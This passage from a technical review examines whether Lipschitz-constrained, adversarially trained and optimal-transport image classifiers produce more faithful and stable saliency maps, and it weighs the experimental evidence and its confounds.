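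Each of these tests can be used to answer only one question, and someone has to choose it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this choice needs its own justification, using the example of notices that American lenders send to people they refuse credit. Whether the explanation in a notice counts as faithful depends on what the notice is supposed to explain, what the rules require the lender to disclose, and what the disclosure is for.

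### Do stability and faithfulness conflict?

Stability isn't enough to make an attribution faithful, as $\min(x,1)$ shows, and faithfulness sometimes requires instability, as with the saliency of $\max(x_1,x_2)$. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. This is partly right, since an attribution map that changes with every bit of noise is hard to learn from.

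*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) argues that if a model is robust, its explanations are also robust, without any trade-off. It argues that if the model isn't robust, smoothing it makes the explanations more robust but can make them less faithful, and it proves that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad.

The maximum function shows that the first claim can't hold for saliency if "robust" means only a small Lipschitz constant. The claim fits removal-based methods better, since their attributions inherit a limit from the model. The second claim agrees with the earlier example of $\sin(30x)/30$, where SmoothGrad greatly understated the slope at zero. According to *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024), the trade-off is sensitive to SmoothGrad's main setting.

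Whether smoothing makes a map less faithful also depends on the size of the input changes the map is meant to describe. Yeh and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey summarise, measure infidelity as the average squared difference between the map's prediction of how a random input change will affect the output and the actual effect. For Gaussian changes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the map with the lowest infidelity is SmoothGrad with the same $\sigma$.

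For $\sin(30x)/30$ at zero, this works out as follows:

- With changes of about 0.001, the exact slope predicts the effect almost perfectly, and SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ misses 99% of it.
- With changes of about 0.1, the typical error is 0.10 for the exact slope and 0.024 for SmoothGrad.

SmoothGrad does better in the second comparison, but only slightly better than predicting no effect, because no single slope describes several waves. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real tension is between describing the model at one point and describing it across a neighbourhood, and that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed. This seems right, as long as the user knows which of the two an attribution map describes: the point or the neighbourhood.

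### Training the map to look right

Training for stability alone can fix a misleading map in place. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, point out that a network's maps can hold steady under attack while it relies on irrelevant background. Their method, EGAT, therefore also trains the network to have maps that highlight the right regions. It minimises

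$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{egl}}+\lambda_3\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ penalises differences in the predicted probabilities and Grad-CAM maps between an image and its adversarially altered copy. $\mathcal L_{\text{egl}}$ penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map and a mask that marks the regions that ought to matter. $\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}$ trains the model on blends of images, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term.

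Chen and colleagues tested their method on eight datasets from two collections with misleading cues or unfamiliar image styles. They report 37% higher accuracy under attack than competing methods, with 16% more training time. Their attribution maps also did better on tests that remove the highlighted regions or keep only those regions.

The removal tests matter more here than how sensible the maps look. The loss rewards the network for having the right map, and Anders and colleagues showed that a network can be given almost any map without changing its predictions on real data. Training could in principle produce such a network by itself, and the map would then highlight the animal while the prediction still depended on the grass. Removing the highlighted regions gives some protection against this, although the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data. A more direct check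 is to put the same animal on a different background and see whether the prediction changes.

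## Do Lipschitz-constrained and adversarially trained networks have better attributions in experiments?

In most experiments, 1-Lipschitz and adversarially trained networks have better attributions. Their saliency maps tend to look more like the object in the picture and to give higher scores to pixels that help with classification. In tests of 1-Lipschitz networks, the maps also changed less between similar images. But the networks in these comparisons usually differ in more than their Lipschitz constants, so something else may have improved the maps. The maps may also differ because training produced a different model, even if the attribution method describes that model no more faithfully than it described the original.

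Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and used convolutional networks. Newer work mainly tries to explain their results.

### Maps that look like the picture

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues computed the gradient of the training loss with respect to each pixel for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In the adversarially trained networks, large gradients followed edges and other features that people notice. They judged this by eye, so they tested only how the gradients looked.

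Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the resemblance between an image $x$ and the gradient of its class score. They call it alignment:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. For the two-pixel image $(3,4)$, the gradient $(0.6,0.8)$ gives an alignment of 5, the highest possible, and the gradient $(0.8,-0.6)$ gives 0.

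If a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of a linear score $\langle w,x\rangle$, then $\alpha(x)$ is exactly the distance from $x$ to the border between the classes, so a more robust prediction requires a gradient that looks more like the image. A ReLU network without bias terms behaves similarly, because doubling its input doubles its output. With bias terms, the relation becomes an inequality. An image far from the border must still have high alignment if the biases contribute little, but high alignment doesn't make a prediction robust.

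To test this, Etmann and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of a penalty on the squared size of the loss gradient, then attacked 1,000 images per network. Median alignment was higher in networks where the attacks had to move the typical image further to change its class. On handwritten digits, alignment rose with robustness at first, then levelled off.

Alignment measures only how much an attribution map looks like the image, so a copy of the image would get the highest possible value even though it doesn't depend on the network. But alignment doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so a network can't raise it just by making all its scores smaller.

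### Do the highlighted pixels matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients are the useful ones:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top $k$% of each image's pixels and the other only the bottom $k$%. All other pixels become zero.
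3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A random ranking would give a difference of about zero. Retraining matters because a network that has only seen complete images may fail on masked ones for reasons unrelated to the ranking.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever $k$ was below 40, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. For adversarially trained ResNets, the difference was positive and grew with the size of the attacks used in training. Results for simple networks with two hidden layers depended on the data. On photographs of house numbers, the ordinary networks had a positive difference, but at $k=10$ the robust ones did better by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. On small pictures of clothing,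 the ordinary networks' rankings were mostly no better than random.

This is only an indirect test of faithfulness, because a new network may learn to use pixels that the original one did not use. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset for which the correct attribution is known. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, and the other a pattern of lines unrelated to the digit. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so a faithful attribution map should highlight only the digit.

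The adversarially trained networks' maps highlighted only the digit, whereas the ordinary networks' maps highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always in the top block, the ordinary networks' maps also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage, because the map for one image also highlights places where other images have their digit.

For example, suppose an input has five features, one of which is $1$ or $-1$ while the others are zero. The sign of the nonzero feature determines the class, so the sum $x_1+\dots+x_5$ classifies every input correctly. At $(0,1,0,0,0)$ its saliency is $(1,1,1,1,1)$. These slopes are correct, since raising any feature would raise the sum, but only the second feature contributed to the output. Shah and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose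 gradients leak in this way.

If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.35, the sum can fall by 1.75, which is enough to change the prediction. A robust classifier can prevent this by ignoring small values. For example, it can replace each feature with a function of it that is zero between $-0.35$ and $0.35$ and has slope 1 outside that range, and sum the results. The attack then cannot change the prediction, and the saliency at $(0,1,0,0,0)$ becomes $(0,1,0,0,0)$. In experiments, adversarial training against attacks of this size produced saliency maps that singled out the one relevant feature.

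Both functions have a global Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt5$ in the 2-norm, because the robust version also has slope 1 in every feature when all five are large. Near the input, however, the local constant is $\sqrt5$ for the plain sum and 1 for the robust version. We therefore can't determine from a network's global Lipschitz constant whether its gradients leak.

### Maps that survive retraining

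Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested whether networks trained on slightly different data have similar maps. They split the data into five parts and trained five networks, each on a different set of four parts. For each image, they compared the map of the network that hadn't seen it with the maps of the four that had. The distance between two maps was 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation. They computed two scores from these distances:

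- MeGe is $1/(1+\bar d)$, where $\bar d$ is the average distance between maps when both networks classify the image correctly. It is high if leaving an image out of the training data hardly affects its map.
- ReCo measures whether maps differ more when only one of the two networks is right. For a threshold distance, it adds the share of closer pairs in which both networks are right to the share of more distant pairs in which only one is, and subtracts 1. The final score uses the threshold that gives the highest result.

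The table shows ReCo on CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Attribution method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

MeGe also improved for every method except Grad-CAM++. These scores measure consistency across retraining, so they give little evidence about faithfulness or about whether a small change to an image would change its map.

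The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint. The 1-Lipschitz network had three convolutional layers, while the other network was a ResNet-18, though their accuracies were similar (78% ± 4 points). Small size alone may make a network's attribution maps more consistent, and Fel and colleagues didn't test an unconstrained network of the same size as the 1-Lipschitz one.

The published ReCo formula can also give a high score when almost all the distances are random. Suppose both networks are right in 80 of 100 pairs, and only one is right in the other 20. If the most distant pair is one of those 20, a threshold just below its distance gives $80/99+1/1-1=0.81$, whatever the other 99 distances are. The published histograms for the 1-Lipschitz networks show a clearer separation between the two groups, so the improvement is probably real, but the exact scores deserve little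 weight.

Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), again links 1-Lipschitz networks to better explanations. It also reports that attribution methods helped real users find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Making attribution maps more consistent may not solve that problem.

### A loss that makes the gradient point to the other class

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) report the most striking results for 1-Lipschitz networks in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. Their networks also use an unusual loss based on optimal transport.

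Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost, where the cost is the distance moved. Here the distributions are the images of two classes, $A$ and $B$. A classical theorem says that the lowest average cost equals the largest difference between the two classes' average scores that any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve. So instead of searching for the cheapest plan directly, one can train a 1-Lipschitz network to push the two averages apart. The loss is

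$$\mathbb E_B[f(x)]-\mathbb E_A[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,m-yf(x))\big],$$

where $y$ is $1$ for class $A$ and $-1$ for class $B$. The last term is a hinge loss with target margin $m$ and weight $\lambda$. The network needs it because pushing the averages apart doesn't by itself produce a good classifier.

At the optimum, the gradient points in a meaningful direction:

1. The plan pairs an image $x$ from class $A$ with an image $z$ from class $B$. The score at $x$ is higher than the score at $z$ by exactly the distance between them.
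2. A 1-Lipschitz function can fall that much only if it has slope 1 along the whole straight line from $x$ to $z$.
3. So the gradient at $x$ has length 1 and points directly away from $z$. Following it downhill leads towards $z$.
4. If the classifier gets both images right, this line crosses the border at distance $f(x)$ from $x$. No border point can be closer, because $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, so this is also the nearest adversarial example.

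Suppose class $A$ contains only the point $(3,4)$, class $B$ only $(0,0)$, and $m=2.5$. The best scores are then $2.5$ and $-2.5$, and the gradient at $(3,4)$ is $(0.6,0.8)$. Moving 2.5 against the gradient leads to $(1.5,2)$, halfway to class $B$'s point. The saliency map shows how much each feature has to change along the way.

Neither the Lipschitz limit nor the loss produces this direction by itself. The function $x_1-1.5$ is 1-Lipschitz and classifies both points correctly, but its gradient is $(1,0)$. Without a Lipschitz limit, multiplying a correct classifier's scores by larger and larger numbers would keep lowering the loss.

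The theory describes a perfect optimum with two classes. Serrurier and colleagues changed the loss for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and gave the hinge part a weight of 500. On simpler datasets, following the gradient visibly turned images into examples of another class, such as by opening a closed mouth. They acknowledge that this worked less well on ImageNet.

### How good are these maps?

The next table compares the saliency maps of optimal-transport networks with those of ordinary networks of similar design. To test faithfulness, the researchers repeatedly replaced a random fifth of the image's patches with noise. Fidelity is the correlation between the replaced patches' total attribution and the drop in the class score. Instability is 1 minus the rank correlation between an image's map and those of randomly altered copies. The CelebA networks detected moustaches in photographs of faces.

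| Images | Fidelity, ordinary | Fidelity, transport | Instability, ordinary | Instability, transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| CelebA | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The transport networks did better in every row, though only barely for fidelity on cats and dogs. A plausible reason for the higher fidelity is that a function with slope 1 along long straight lines behaves more like a linear function, so its slope at the image better describes the effect of large changes.

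However, an instability of 0.60 means a rank correlation of only 0.40 between an image's attribution map and the map of an altered copy. The alterations were random, so a deliberate attack might well lower the correlation further.

Other methods had mixed results on ImageNet. Grad-CAM's fidelity was lower on the transport network than on the ordinary one (0.03 against 0.05), and SmoothGrad's was almost zero on both. The SmoothGrad result is puzzling, because Serrurier and colleagues describe saliency and SmoothGrad as practically equivalent on transport networks. They base this on the distance between the two methods' maps, but on ImageNet that distance was almost as small for the ordinary network.

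On BlockMNIST, the transport network did about as well as the adversarially trained one. Among the 20% of pixels with the highest saliency, about 17% lay in the uninformative block for both networks, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary network.

Serrurier and colleagues also compared ImageNet maps with ClickMe, a collection of human judgements about which parts of an image matter for recognising the object. A score of 1 means that a map matches people's judgements as closely as those judgements match each other.

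| Network | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Transport network, 50 million parameters | 70.0% | 0.57 |
| Transport network, 25 million parameters | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| ResNet50 trained to imitate human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| Swin, an image transformer | 85.2% | 0.03 |

The transport networks' maps agreed more closely with human judgments than the maps of a network trained for that purpose. Serrurier and colleagues take this as a sign that the transport networks rely less on misleading cues, such as the background. That follows only if the maps are faithful, and a fidelity of 0.24 is modest evidence that they are. A map that always highlighted the middle of the picture might also agree fairly well with human judgments, since photographs usually show their subject near the centre.

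Adversarial training made no difference to the agreement, so robustness alone can't explain the transport networks' score. But the adversarial training may have been mild, since it lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

The transport networks take three to six times as long to train as ordinary ones. The two also differ in their loss, activation function, normalisation and linear layers, so the comparison can't show which of these improved the maps.

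### Why do robust networks have recognisable gradients?

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, explain the effect by the shape of the border between classes. "Normal" here means perpendicular to the border. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the border everywhere. In an ordinary ReLU network, the gradient at an image may be far from perpendicular to the nearest part of the border, because the gradient can change several times between the image and the border.

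They bound the difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest border point by $\lambda d$, where $d$ is the distance to the border and $\lambda$ is the saliency map's own Lipschitz constant. This explanation therefore requires low curvature, not just a small slope. To connect robust predictions with stable gradients, they cite the theorem from *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that fails for the maximum function, along with experiments in which the two occurred together.

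In their experiments, the average distance between the two gradients was 59.9 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it fell from 8.48 to 0.41. These distances aren't normalised, so part of the drop may come from shorter gradients. Smaller distances were also only weakly linked to better-looking maps. They correlated with better results on two measures of how well a map locates the object (0.40 and 0.46) but not on two others ($-0.19$ and 0.07).

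In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer another explanation. Real images vary only in certain directions, and they argue that robust training mainly removes the part of the gradient that points away from the data. A penalty on the gradient's squared length applies to both this part and the part along the data. The network needs the part along the data to tell the classes apart, so shrinking it makes classification harder, while shrinking the other part doesn't reduce accuracy on real images.

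For example, if two temperature sensors always agree, such a penalty favours a model that averages them over one that uses either alone, because the average has a shorter gradient, which points exactly along the data. The attribution map changes because the model has changed, and the attribution method itself is no better.

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, noise or adversarial examples, each at several strengths. They estimated the directions in which images vary with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then compared each classifier's gradient with the direction in which, according to an image generator, a picture would become more typical of its class. There were three stages:

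- With weak robust training, the network was accurate but sensitive to changes that lead away from the data, and its gradients looked like noise.
- With stronger training, that sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the data stayed about the same. The gradients looked most natural at this stage.
- With very strong training, sensitivity along the data fell too. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the gradients became less recognisable.

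The last stage is good evidence that a smaller slope doesn't always give a better map. The comparison with an image generator tests appearance, but another experiment tested what the network depends on. Srinivas and colleagues added an irrelevant letter "A" to pictures of digits and applied noise to either the letter or the digit. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

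Adversarial training also often gives sparse maps, in which only a few pixels have high scores. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the norm that limits the attack. Training against attacks limited in the $\infty$-norm acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the dual norm, and such penalties are known to favour solutions with many zeros.

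For example, suppose $x_1$ is always twice $x_2$ in the data. The linear scores $x_1$ and $0.8x_1+0.4x_2$ agree on every real input. Training against $\infty$-norm attacks favours the first score, which has the smaller sum of absolute slopes (1 against 1.2) and the map $(1,0)$. Training against 2-norm attacks favours the second, which has the smaller gradient 2-norm (0.89 against 1) and the map $(0.8,0.4)$. The choice of attack norm in training can therefore make a map sparser.

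Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit where the amount of data and the network's width grow to infinity and the attack size shrinks to zero. They analyse a close variant of adversarial training that is identical to it only for certain losses. Their experiments on deeper networks also found sparser gradients after adversarial training.

### Which comparisons isolate the Lipschitz constant?

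| Experiment | Difference between the networks | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Etmann and colleagues | strength of a gradient penalty | appearance |
| Srinivas and colleagues | type and strength of robust training | appearance, and sensitivity to an irrelevant letter |
| Shah and colleagues | adversarial examples in training | usefulness of pixels, and faithfulness on BlockMNIST |
| Fel and colleagues | Lipschitz limit and architecture | consistency after retraining |
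| Serrurier and colleagues | Lipschitz limit, loss and several types of layer | faithfulness, stability and agreement with people |

The gradient penalties come closest to isolating the effect of the slope, but they constrain it only on average and at the training images, so they don't enforce a Lipschitz limit everywhere. They may also reduce curvature. Khan and colleagues varied only the Lipschitz limit, so their comparison is cleaner, but it covers removal-based attributions.

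Differences in training settings can also distort a comparison. Mehrpanah and colleagues made saliency maps steadier just by raising the learning rate, and they note that earlier work rarely reported how much such choices matter. Serrurier and colleagues trained their own ImageNet network but compared it with a ready-made ResNet50, so the two networks' training settings probably differed too.

The evidence supports different explanations for different improvements. Reduced sensitivity in directions away from the data best explains why attribution maps look more natural, because it also explains the decline under very strong adversarial training. The maps' stability depends on curvature. For the transport networks, the loss is essential according to the theory, but the theory fits least well on ImageNet, where the networks' maps agreed so closely with people.

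A Lipschitz limit can't be completely separated from the loss. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 has the same effect on training as keeping it at 1 and multiplying the scores by 10 before computing the loss. With cross-entropy, this multiplication is the same as lowering the temperature, which reduces the reward for large margins. A clean experiment would train one 1-Lipschitz architecture with one loss, vary only the multiplier, and compare the attribution maps at similar accuracy. None of these studies did this for gradient-based attributions.
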